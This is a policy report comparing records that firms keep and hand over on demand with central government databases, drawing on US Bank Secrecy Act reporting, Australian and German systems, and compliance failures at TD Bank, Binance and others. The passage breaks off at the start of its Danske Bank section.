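# Company-Held Records with Government Access on Demand Compared with Central Government Databases

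## What are the two ways of keeping records for the government?

Governments use records of private activity, such as payments, telephone calls, flights and company ownership, to investigate crime, collect tax and guard against attack. Firms make most of these records in their ordinary business. A government can rely on company-held records, which the law requires firms to keep and which the government sees only when a report is due or an official requests them. Or it can build a central database, which the government operates itself or through a contractor. The database routinely receives records before anyone has come under suspicion.

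The same choice now arises for compute data, the records of which customers use large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), how many chips they use, and for how long. Governments are interested in these records because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable AI models, but the records can also reveal customers' commercial plans. People disagree about whether the records should stay with the firms that rent out the chips or go into a central government database.

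### One transfer, two routes

When a customer of an American bank wires $5,000 to a relative in Portugal, the bank must follow two regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 US law that makes financial firms keep records and file certain reports. Both regulations apply to transfers of $3,000 or more. The "travel rule" requires the bank to send the customer's name, address and account number with the payment order, along with the amount, the date and the identity of the receiving bank. A recordkeeping rule requires it to keep much the same details on file. The bank must hold these records for five years but need not report them to the government, according to *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010), guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives and stores reports under the act. If a transfer looks suspicious, however, the bank must file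 a suspicious activity report, a confidential report of a possible link to crime. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had planned to make firms keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, but they withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), so the $3,000 threshold still applies.

Suppose a year later an investigator becomes interested in the relative. She can't see any record of the transfer, so she has to work out which bank sent the money, serve it with a subpoena or a warrant, and wait for its staff to retrieve the file. Many agencies do this regularly, and in a 2010 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, FinCEN conceded that the agencies' demands were sometimes inconsistent and overlapping.

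If the customer had banked in Sydney, the bank would have had to send a record of the transfer to the government within ten business days. AUSTRAC's *Reporting* explains that Australian firms must report international transfers of any value to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency. Each report must identify the payer, the payee and every institution in the chain between them, and may also have to include the amount, the dates and any message from the payer. An investigator with access to these reports can search for the relative's name without knowing which bank to ask. If she needs something the report lacks, such as further details of the account, AUSTRAC or a partner agency can send the bank a notice that it must answer. These reporting duties will stay in force until at least March 2029, when firms can begin to move to a new form of report.

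The United States has considered doing the same. In 2010 FinCEN proposed that banks and money transmitters report their cross-border transfers to it. Its announcement noted that the firms already kept essentially the same information and had to produce it on demand, so almost the only change would have been who held the records. The proposal drew opposition, and about five years later FinCEN had still not finalized it, according to Adams in *FinCEN Slated to Reintroduce 5-Year-Old Cross-Border Proposal in August*.

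### Four choices that are easy to confuse

The American and Australian systems differ in where records are stored, but also in ways that have little to do with storage. Arguments about custody often conflate these differences, so it helps to separate four choices: who stores the record, what causes it to be transferred, who runs the search, and who learns that a search took place.

The most visible difference is who stores the records. Usually it is the firm or the state, but a private body can also store them for a whole industry. When FinCEN surveyed financial firms before its 2010 proposal, one of their main suggestions was to get the data from SWIFT, the messaging network that carries payment orders between banks, or from another central repository.

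A record passes from a firm to the government when a specific event, the trigger, occurs. In Australia the trigger is money crossing the border, and nobody exercises judgement. A bank files a suspicious activity report only when it suspects something, so anything it doesn't notice goes unreported. A subpoena depends on an investigator who already has some reason to ask. The choice of trigger therefore determines whose judgement the system relies on and how many innocent people's records the government holds.

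Whoever stores the records usually searches them too, but doesn't have to. A government can ask companies to search their records, or it can search the companies' files itself. Both arrangements exist, and in both the companies keep the records.

The last choice is who learns of a search, and it gets the least attention. A bank that receives a subpoena knows that someone is investigating its customer. It might warn the customer, which is why investigators often want secrecy. It might also contest the demand in court or publish how many demands it receives. When an agency searches its own database, no outsider has to know, and any check on the search has to come from inside the government or from a court or watchdog with access to the logs.

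### Mixed systems

Hardly any real system falls at one end on all four counts. American banking is the clearest example of a mix. The raw transfer records stay with the banks, while FinCEN stores the suspicious activity reports that banks file about some of those transfers. FinCEN also stores reports about physical cash, which don't come from the transfer records. Financial firms report large cash transactions, and travellers who enter the country with more than $10,000 in currency must declare it themselves. The government's central database therefore covers only the cases that met a reporting condition.

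An American programme under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the government search records that stay with the banks. As FinCEN (2025) describes it, an agency investigating terrorism or money laundering submits the names of its suspects, and FinCEN posts them on a secure portal every two weeks. Financial institutions across the country must then check the names against accounts from the past 12 months and other transactions from the past six months. They have two weeks to report any match, and those that find nothing do not reply. A match is only a lead, and the investigator still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get documents. The programme helps investigators who do not know which bank to ask, and it does not require a central store of transfers, but it shows the suspect's name to every institution on the list. Agencies use it sparingly. Counting from late 2002,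 FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests by September 2025 and, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026), 8,786 by the end of March 2026.

In Germany, by contrast, each bank must keep its own data file with the number of every account, its opening and closing dates, and the names of the holder and anyone else who may draw on it. *Account information access system*, an article in the 2017 annual report of the financial regulator BaFin, describes how BaFin automatically retrieves entries from these files for its own supervision and for other authorities such as law enforcement. Under the version of the law in UNODC's *Section 24c*, a 2019 entry in a United Nations database of legislation, the authority that makes a request is responsible for its permissibility, and BaFin checks this only if it has particular grounds to do so. Although the banks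 hold the data, for an investigator the system works much like a central database of account holders.

| System | Who stores the records | Trigger | Who runs the search | Who learns of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transfer records | The bank | A legal demand, or the bank's own suspicion | The bank | The bank that receives the demand |
| US section 314(a) requests | The bank | A match with a name the government has sent | The bank | Every institution that receives the names |
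| German account files | The bank | A request from an authority | BaFin, automatically | BaFin and the authority; no bank employee has to act |
| Australian transfer reports | AUSTRAC | Any transfer across the border | Government agencies | Only the government, unless it asks the firm for more |

### The case for leaving records with firms

In August 2013, after disclosures about surveillance by the National Security Agency, President Obama set up a five-member Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. The group's report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), advised ending the agency's store of Americans' phone records. It also recommended that, as a rule, the government should not collect and store unprocessed personal information in bulk for later foreign intelligence searches without review by senior policymakers, and that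 any programme that does so should be narrowly tailored to an important government interest.

The group's reasoning starts from the fact that a central government database would mostly hold information about law-abiding people. They thought it unrealistic to say that people gave up their privacy when they handed data to a bank or a telephone company, since nobody can live a modern life without banks and telephones. They also argued that letting the government collect everything but search it only with good grounds would not protect people enough. Any standard short of certainty will sometimes pick out an innocent person, and searching a database that covers every part of life exposes far more about that person than a traditional search would. An analyst may break the rule out of personal animosity, or for blackmail or politics, and an outsider may break in. A later government may also decide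 to use the database for something else. On this last point the group cited the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry of the 1970s into abuses by the intelligence agencies, which had warned that centralised information "creates a temptation to use it for improper purposes".

The group accepted that a central store might make the country somewhat safer. But it argued that the extra safety had to be worth the loss of privacy and public trust, and that without a central store the government could still get specific records from specific firms by court order.

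Much of this argument is about what could happen, and the group reported finding no official efforts to suppress dissent. It also acknowledged problems with its preferred approach. Searching several companies' databases at once might be slow, some companies might not keep the data long enough, and keeping it would cost them money. The group hoped that engineering and voluntary agreements would solve most of these problems. If they didn't, Congress could require companies to keep the records for no more than about two years, at the government's expense, or authorise a private organisation to hold them all.

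The principle covers only bulk personal information that the government gathers for foreign intelligence. The group excluded collections about a selected subset of people, such as airline passenger lists. The principle leaves open how to treat records about companies, or records that a tax office or a regulator wants.

### The case for a central store

FinCEN's 2010 notice defends a central store for records that firms already had to keep. Its main argument is that some patterns can't be seen from any one firm's records. A customer who regularly sends modest sums abroad through one bank may attract no attention. If the same customer does this at a dozen banks, only someone who can see all the banks' records will notice. The government can also match transfers against tax records, trade data and classified intelligence, none of which it can give to a bank. A single store would also reduce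 the number of subpoenas that different agencies send to the same bank for the same information.

The Federal Register notice uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show what reliance on firms can miss. About $130,000 of the $400,000 to $500,000 that paid for the attacks came into the country by electronic transfer from supporters abroad. The transactions did not look unusual, and no bank filed a suspicious activity report on them. Yet several of the transfers were above $3,000 and involved someone who was already under investigation, or whom agencies could have identified as a person of interest if they had shared intelligence in the way a 2004 law later provided for. The case is a fair illustration of the weakness of relying on suspicion to trigger reports, but it is weaker evidence that a database would have stopped the attacks. The right transfers are much easier to pick out afterwards,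 and FinCEN itself acknowledged that no single provision of the 2004 law would have prevented the attacks.

FinCEN also ran a test in which it obtained a sample of transfer records from several large institutions and compared three months of them with its own cases. It found a substantial number of matches and new leads. The records seem clearly useful, but FinCEN got the sample using its existing power to demand records from firms, so the test is weaker evidence that the government needs to hold all such records all the time.

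The other common argument for a central database is speed. One round of section 314(a) requests takes two weeks, while a database search can take seconds. The advantage is smaller for very recent events, because an Australian report may reach AUSTRAC ten business days after the transfer, while the bank has the record at once. The government also still depends on firms to supply good records. In the 1990s, investigators complained to the US Treasury that some bank records were incomplete or arrived too late to help, and a bank that keeps poor records will presumably file poor reports. In Australia, firms that report late or not at all can face heavy fines.

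### Three tests

Each side in this debate tends to stress the harms that its own arrangement avoids. Comparing the two arrangements across banking, telephones, air travel and other fields requires asking the same questions in each field, and three of those questions cover most of the dispute.

Breach exposure means how much a thief could take in one break-in and how many copies of the records there are to steal. A central database stores many firms' records together, and it usually adds a copy because the firms still need their own. Company-held records also increase exposure if the law makes firms keep data they would otherwise have deleted.

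Oversight covers whether someone other than the searcher must approve a search beforehand, and whether anyone can find out about it afterwards and judge if it was proper. Courts, legislators and inspectors can provide oversight. Companies can too, if they learn of the search and the law lets them object or speak about it.

Cost includes what the government spends on building and running a database, what firms spend on keeping, reporting or retrieving records, and the time investigators spend tracking them down. Who bears the cost matters as well as how large it is. FinCEN's contractor surveyed 279 financial firms before the 2010 proposal. The 81 that replied expected regular reporting to cost them more than answering subpoenas did. FinCEN's own study concluded that letting SWIFT report for the banks would cut the banks' costs considerably and raise FinCEN's slightly.

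## What must banks keep, and what makes them report?

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were making more use of banks. The Act lets the Treasury decide which records financial firms must keep and which they must report. The rules now also cover casinos, insurers, stockbrokers and dealers in precious metals. Most of what a bank learns about a customer never reaches the government. The bank sends the government a record only if the customer handles a large amount of cash, the bank becomes suspicious, or the government asks.

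### What stays at the bank

When a bank opens an account, it must record the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, usually a Social Security number, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN no longer requires banks to repeat this check each time the same company opens another account. In November 2026 it proposed adding that relief to its regulations, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*.

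As the customer uses the account, the bank adds statements and details of larger transfers to the file. It must also record who buys cashier's cheques or money orders with substantial sums of cash. It generally has to keep each record for five years, though for identity details the five years begin only when the account closes. Existing law also requires the bank to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, according to FinCEN's notice of a proposed rule on compliance programmes (2026).

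### Large cash transactions

Since 1972 a Treasury rule has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything is wrong. When a customer deposits $12,000 in cash, the bank checks her identity and has 15 days to file a currency transaction report with FinCEN. The form asks for her name, address, Social Security number and occupation. If someone else brought in the money for her, the bank may have to identify that person too. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found 57 fields on the form.

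A published threshold is easy to avoid. Someone with $18,000 can pay in $9,000 at each of two branches. Since 1987, banks have therefore had to add up the cash transactions that they know a person has made in one business day, including those at other branches and cash machines. If the customer pays in the rest the next day, the bank doesn't have to file a cash report, but the customer may have committed structuring, the federal crime of splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report. The crime depends on the person's purpose, so a shopkeeper who pays in her takings of $9,000 every evening does nothing wrong, but a man who splits up an honest inheritance to avoid the report breaks the law. Banks must report any structuring they notice as suspicious, which catches some of the deposits that the threshold misses.

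The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculated that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Banks may exempt some regular customers, such as listed companies and certain businesses that use a lot of cash. But large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do so, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing a report. Banks find it hard to tell, for example, whether a grocery shop that also sends money abroad earns too much from those transfers to qualify. They therefore file many reports on grocery shops and petrol stations, and investigators open these reports less often than those on other kinds of business.

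### A $200 threshold near the Mexican border

In 1988 Congress, worried that launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000, gave the Treasury the power to order extra reports from firms in a particular area. Under present law, such an order lasts at most 180 days unless the Treasury renews it. In March 2025 FinCEN used this power, mainly against drug cartels, in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California. It ordered money services businesses there, such as shops that cash cheques and send money abroad, to report every cash transaction above $200. Banks kept the $10,000 threshold (ABA Banking Journal, *Court orders pause for southwest border geographic targeting order*, 2025).

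*Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how the order affected one shop in San Diego. The shop usually has one person on duty, and many of its customers have low incomes and no bank account. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a cash report. Under the order it would have to report at least 99% of its transactions, which it estimated would take 14 to 17 extra hours of work a day. The order applied to the shop for only about a week, but the owner said that in that time the shop lost 50 to 60% of the customers to whom she explained the new rules. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. Others planned to use shops outside the area, one of which was a five-minute drive away.

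These estimates come from a business that was suing the government, though other shops reported similar losses. The court accepted that the order threatened the shop's survival, and in July 2026 it upheld an injunction that stopped FinCEN from enforcing the order in the San Diego area. The court held that what FinCEN called an order was probably a rule, because it applied to a whole class of unnamed businesses, and that FinCEN should therefore have published a draft and invited comments. It also held that FinCEN had probably failed to consider what the reports would cost. The government's only evidence that FinCEN had considered the cost was a draft memo dated "March XX", with no sign that a senior official had approved it. One of the three judges dissented because he thought the shop hadn't properly shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

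Businesses in Texas also sued, and in April 2025 a judge there halted the order for ten members of a trade association, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bondi Blocked From Enforcing New Bar for Money Transfer Reports*. The businesses complained that the order gave banks an unfair advantage, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. FinCEN let the $200 order expire in September 2025 and replaced it with one that had a $1,000 threshold. It has since renewed that order with changes to the area covered. The latest version leaves out California and Arizona and runs until 1 March 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, is considering a challenge from Texas, according to Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit*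 (2026), a statement from the San Diego shop's lawyers.

A $10,000 threshold limits cash reports to people who handle unusual amounts of cash, but a $200 threshold covers almost anyone who cashes a pay cheque. It would have given FinCEN something close to a complete record of these shops' cash business. A launderer could still have avoided the report by making the same five-minute drive as the honest customers. In 1989, the Treasury planned to keep such orders confidential so that criminals wouldn't move to a branch that the order didn't cover, but FinCEN published the 2025 order in the Federal Register.

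### Pressure to raise the thresholds

Nationally, most of the pressure is to raise the thresholds. A Senate bill of October 2025 would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). The House Financial Services Committee (2026) criticised FinCEN in a June 2026 letter for leaving the thresholds out of its proposed rule on compliance programmes. FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might act (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that his department was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). The national threshold is still $10,000.

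According to an earlier GAO review, FinCEN estimated that doubling the reporting thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65% and their suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

Some of the lost reports would concern people whom investigators care about. According to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, the main subject appeared in a cash report of less than $20,000 in nearly half of the investigations that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025. That is a reason for caution, but the figure doesn't show how often the report affected the case, or how many of the same people also appeared in larger reports.

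### Suspicion

A suspicious activity report depends on somebody's judgement. A bank must generally file one when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. For money services businesses, the threshold is usually $2,000. The transaction might look like laundering, fraud or tax evasion, or it might make no sense for that customer. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It describes in writing what happened and why it seems wrong. It must also keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators who ask.

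The bank may not tell the customer about the report or otherwise reveal that it exists, since a suspect who knew might move the money. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank may still discuss the underlying facts with the customer, according to Morrison Foerster. It can ask her where the money came from, or tell her that it has restricted her account because it suspects fraud. She can therefore learn that the bank has concerns, but not whether it has told the government, so she has no opportunity to correct a mistaken report.

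Banks have good reason to report too much. Suppose a report costs a bank $100 in staff time, and failing to report a customer who turns out to be a launderer costs it $1 million in fines. Filing then saves the bank money on average whenever it thinks the chance of such a fine is above one in 10,000. Real penalties can be much larger, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion of them in fiscal 2025. A bank that reports an innocent customer in good faith faces no comparable risk. When FinCEN announced its proposed programme rule in April 2026, Bessent complained that Washington had asked firms to measure success "by the volume of paperwork".

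It is hard to know how many reports are purely defensive, because a bank that files too readily and a bank that sees a lot of crime both produce many reports. The number of reports has grown slowly, from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. According to FinCEN, the ten largest filers filed about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024. The clearest sign of defensive filing comes from cash reports. Banks openly say they file these on customers they might be able to exempt, because filing is safer.

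### Requests to thousands of firms

Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an investigator starts with a name and firms check it against their own recent records. If a suspected launderer has accounts at two banks in Ohio and one in Florida, only those three banks report a match. The investigator then knows where to send subpoenas, and the government learns nothing about any other customer.

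According to FinCEN (2026), 114 law enforcement agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies in fiscal 2025. Of these requests, 58 concerned terrorism and the rest concerned money laundering. The system reached 13,887 financial institutions, which sent back 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each name. If every institution checked every name, they made about 96 million comparisons, and about one in 1,500 produced a match. The government could have run the same searches in a central database, but it would have had to hold the names of everyone with an account.

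Investigators can't use Section 314(a) to find a suspect whose name they don't know. Firms also search only recent records, so they can miss an account that closed two years ago. Section 314(a) is used much less than FinCEN's own database, which authorised users searched 63.9 million times in the same year.

A related provision, section 314(b), lets firms that register with FinCEN share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorism. This partly answers FinCEN's argument that only a central store can reveal a pattern spread over several banks. But although more than 7,200 firms have registered, only a little over 1% of suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing. A bank also has to notice something odd before it has a reason to ask the others.

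### How many reports there are, and how many get used

The figures below come from FinCEN and cover the main reports that it receives under the act.

| Report | Trigger | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash at a financial firm | 20.6 million | 21.5 million |
| Suspicious activity report | The firm's suspicion | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
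| Foreign account report | Accounts held abroad | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Business cash report | More than $10,000 in cash paid to any other business | 431,800 | 420,400 |
| Currency transport report | More than $10,000 in currency carried across the border | 128,100 | 132,400 |

FinCEN received almost 29 million reports in fiscal 2025, so the Bank Secrecy Act creates a large central database even though it leaves most records with the banks. Three quarters of the reports are currency transaction reports, which most resemble a central database because firms file them routinely, before anyone is under suspicion. Suspicious activity reports also go into the database, but only after a firm has singled someone out.

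The best evidence on how many of these reports investigators use comes from GAO, though it covers only currency transaction reports. Firms filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4%, or roughly nine million, through FinCEN's search portal in that period. That figure understates total use because nine federal agencies also download the data into their own systems, and FinCEN doesn't track what they do with it there. Even including access data that GAO obtained from several agencies' internal systems, investigators in 2023 opened less than 3% of the reports filed over the decade.

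Reports that no one opens may still be useful, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter, and the duty to report may discourage criminals from taking cash to a bank at all. GAO also surveyed the 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. It estimated that nearly all the agencies used the reports and considered them important. It concluded that FinCEN could collect fewer reports without making them less useful to investigators. That seems right up to a point, but based on the IRS figures, a large increase in the threshold would probably lose some reports that investigators use.

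The agencies' own figures show how often the people they investigate appear in the database. According to FinCEN, reports were linked to 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organised crime and drugs programme, and to 15.1% in its international terrorism programme. Of the cases IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had at least one report about the main subject. Such a link doesn't prove that the report helped, since a business owner who handles a lot of cash will have reports on file whether or not anyone needs them.

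Only 11.7% of the new IRS cases originated from a report under the act. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report, or about 10% and 1% of all new cases. Currency transaction reports seem to be useful mainly for adding detail to cases that investigators have already opened. Investigators could get much of that detail from the bank, but they would first have to know which bank to ask.

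### One customer and three kinds of error

Ana, an imaginary restaurant owner, takes many of her payments in cash. After a busy holiday weekend she deposits $13,000 in cash, and the bank files a currency transaction report. She earned the money legally, so the report is a false alarm. Reporting thresholds produce many false alarms, mostly about people whose work involves cash. The rule is at least predictable, because Ana can look it up and the bank would have filed the same report on anyone else who made that deposit.

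Ana dislikes the form, so after the next holiday she deposits $7,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday. The bank files no cash report, but an employee may notice that her habits have changed and file a suspicious activity report. That report would be partly right, because Ana has probably committed the crime of structuring, but it could also lead investigators to suspect her of hiding drug money. Whether the bank files one depends on its software, how well the staff know her, and how much they fear a fine, so another bank might not report the same deposits.

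Suppose Ana starts laundering $2,000 a week for a cousin by mixing it with her takings. The bank files the same kind of report as before on weekends when she would have gone over $10,000 anyway, and files nothing on the others. Nobody at the bank becomes suspicious, because her restaurant just seems to be doing a little better. If the police learn about the cousin and send only his name to the banks under section 314(a), they won't find the money, because the account is in Ana's name. If they send Ana's name, every firm where she has a recent account should report a match, including firms that never noticed anything odd. But if the police are wrong about her, they will have named her as a suspected launderer to nearly 14,000 firms.

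These errors also leave different records. The report on Ana's honest weekend goes into FinCEN's database, where hundreds of agencies can find it under her name. Mistaken reports of suspicion go there too. When a firm finds no match for a name, it sends the government nothing. The database can also preserve evidence that firms no longer have. In 2023, investigators could still search for cash reports from 2014, even though a bank could lawfully have thrown away its own records of the same deposits by then.

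## Do firms keep and report what the law requires?

A government that leaves records with firms relies on them to keep the records properly and notice what they must report. For the first 15 years of the Bank Secrecy Act, nobody knew how well American banks were doing this.

### Weak compliance before 1985

In 1979 an analysis unit of the US Customs Service searched its computer files for cash reports from the Federal Reserve's member banks for the first three months of 1978. The head of the unit concluded that up to half of the banks were filing no reports. Over four years, however, bank examiners cited only about 1% of the institutions they examined for failing to report.

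GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) gives reasons to distrust both figures. Many small banks may have had nothing to report, and some forms were too incomplete for a computer to identify which bank had sent them. The examiners' checks weren't thorough either, since their procedures didn't require them to read any cash reports or to ask the IRS whether a bank had reported a particular transaction. A Treasury official told Congress in 1980 that other agencies, mainly the IRS, had generally uncovered the serious violations.

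Comparing two independent sets of records worked better. Figures presented at a Senate hearing showed that in 1979 three banks each deposited between $24.6 million and $39 million in cash at the Federal Reserve's Miami branch that did not appear in cash reports. This evidence still needed checking, because some of the money could have come from other banks, whose deposits did not have to be reported.

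In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks over four years. Its chairman blamed lawyers for misreading a five-year-old regulation, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*. Federal investigators found the transactions while investigating a Boston family with alleged links to organised crime. The $500,000 fine was the largest yet for such an offence and equalled about 0.04% of the unreported money.

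The bank had also accepted $7.3 million in cash from relatives of Gennaro Angiulo, the alleged head of that crime network. It filed no reports on them because a branch manager had put the family on a list of exempt customers. The Los Angeles Times article *Senators Assail ‘Abysmal’ Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering* describes a 1985 hearing at which the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervises national banks, admitted that examiners in Massachusetts had ignored warnings about laundering in 1982. GAO's *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance*, published later in 1985, found that regulators gave compliance examinations low priority and tended to assign them to less experienced staff.

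The Boston case led other banks to report far more cash transactions. The IRS received 68,218 cash reports in January 1985 and more than 270,000 a month about a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). Larger fines followed, with Crocker National Bank paying $2.25 million for 7,877 unreported transactions and Bank of America paying $4.75 million for 17,000 violations, or roughly $280 per violation in both cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*, the Treasury credited government auditors with uncovering Bank of America's violations, but the bank maintained that it had volunteered many of them itself.

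The Boston fine was too small to explain the increase by itself. The criminal conviction, the publicity and the fear of prosecution probably mattered more. It is also unclear how many of the extra reports the law required. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) found that the IRS had a major backlog of unprocessed reports from January 1985 to March 1986.

### TD Bank: payments that nobody checked

In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate cash reports and fail to maintain a proper compliance programme. The bank had over 10 million customers, and its programme looked adequate on paper. It agreed to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which covers its conduct from January 2014 to October 2023.

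Large banks cannot have staff look at every payment, so they use software that compares payments with a set of rules and produces an alert when one matches. An analyst then decides whether the payment deserves a suspicious activity report. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD did not run 92% of its transactions by number, or 74% by value, through this software. It left out 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, including domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and transfers between TD accounts.

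Much of that money must have been wages and household bills, so the figure is a poor measure of how much crime the bank missed. But TD had no good reason to assume the payments were safe. It had excluded them from monitoring by about 2011 and never systematically reviewed the decision. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, employees proposed monitoring domestic transfers, without success.

The main reason was cost. Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Each alert a rule generates takes up an analyst's time, so fewer rules saved money. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new rules and removed at least nine. In 2011 it had switched off several rules on large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, and it left them off for 11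 years.

Some of TD Bank's existing monitoring could hardly have worked. In 2020 the bank began checking payments on Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, with two rules meant for wire transfers. The rules flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but the bank capped each customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days. In 2021, executives told the regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

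FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) also alleges that TD knowingly spent about a tenth as much as its peers on this work, and that managers didn't tell supervisors how large the gaps were. TD neither admitted nor denied the allegations that went beyond its plea.

TD's failures involved its staff as well as its software. Da Ying Sze, a money launderer, and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021. Sze sometimes brought in more than $1 million in cash in a day, and he gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 in total. When one employee asked how this could not be money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some staff sent warnings to the compliance department, but the understaffed team that handled them told branches to stop sending repeat warnings about certain customers, including Sze's network.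 Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk.

TD did send the government cash reports on these deposits, but 564 of the reports, covering about $413 million, did not identify Sze as the man who had brought in the money. They usually named only the people whose accounts he was using, so an investigator who searched FinCEN's database for Sze would have missed them. A central database of all payments would have included the transfers that TD's software skipped, but it would have held the same wrong names.

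Outsiders exposed much of what TD Bank had missed. TD filed a suspicious activity report on a supposed jewellery business only after law enforcement raised the matter, by which time the business had moved nearly $120 million through the bank in 13 months. Five employees helped launderers move about $39 million to Colombia, often for bribes, and TD did not identify their role until the authorities arrested one of them in October 2023. The bank did not voluntarily disclose its wrongdoing, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

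TD owed about $1.9 billion to the Justice Department and $1.3 billion to FinCEN. Some of the penalties counted towards others, so the total was a little over $3 billion, more than a year's profit for TD's American bank. TD also agreed to five years of probation, a three-year monitor for the Justice Department and a four-year one for FinCEN, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). Another condition capped the total assets of its American banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). An independent consultant must also search TD's past transactions for suspicious activity the bank should have reported, according to FinCEN. Such a search is possible only where the bank still has the records.

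TD has continued to make money in the United States despite the limit on its assets. In August 2026 its American profits were growing rapidly and it still planned to open 100 branches there, according to *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026). In December the bank still described repairing its anti-money-laundering controls as a priority, according to *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

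Two former TD Bank employees received prison sentences in July 2026 for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts, according to Ni (2026), in *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*. In October another former employee admitted laundering about $4.8 million for Colombian criminals in exchange for small bribes, according to Appel (2026), in *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals*.

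### Binance: customers without names

TD usually knew who held its accounts, but Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, often didn't. According to Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange’s AML-Related Violations*, prosecutors alleged that anyone with an email address could open an account and trade without further identification. FinCEN's consent order (2023) puts Binance's daily trading volume above that of roughly the next nine exchanges combined.

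Binance launched a separate platform for Americans in September 2019 but let some of its largest American customers, who brought in much of its revenue, stay on the main exchange. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, admitted in his guilty plea that he knew American rules applied to the company because it had so many American users.

Those rules required Binance to report suspicious transactions. According to a Treasury statement published by the IRS, the company's former chief compliance officer told staff that Zhao's policy was not to report them. Binance never filed a suspicious activity report, leaving well over 100,000 suspicious transactions unreported. This went on for about six years, from the exchange's opening in 2017 to the settlement in November 2023.

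FinCEN could have seen from its own database that Binance filed no reports. But the failure to file was illegal only because Binance did business with Americans, and it took an investigation to establish how much the company had left out. The missing identity checks may have done more lasting damage than the missing reports, because a consultant can review old payments later but can't easily identify customers who were never asked for their names.

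FinCEN imposed a $3.4 billion penalty and a five-year monitor on Binance and required it to leave the United States completely. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, but the pardon did not cover the company.

### Danske Bank: false assurances

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, misled the American banks that handled its dollar payments. A foreign bank usually makes such payments through an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account. The American bank sees the payment, but it relies on the foreign bank to know the customer and check for money laundering.

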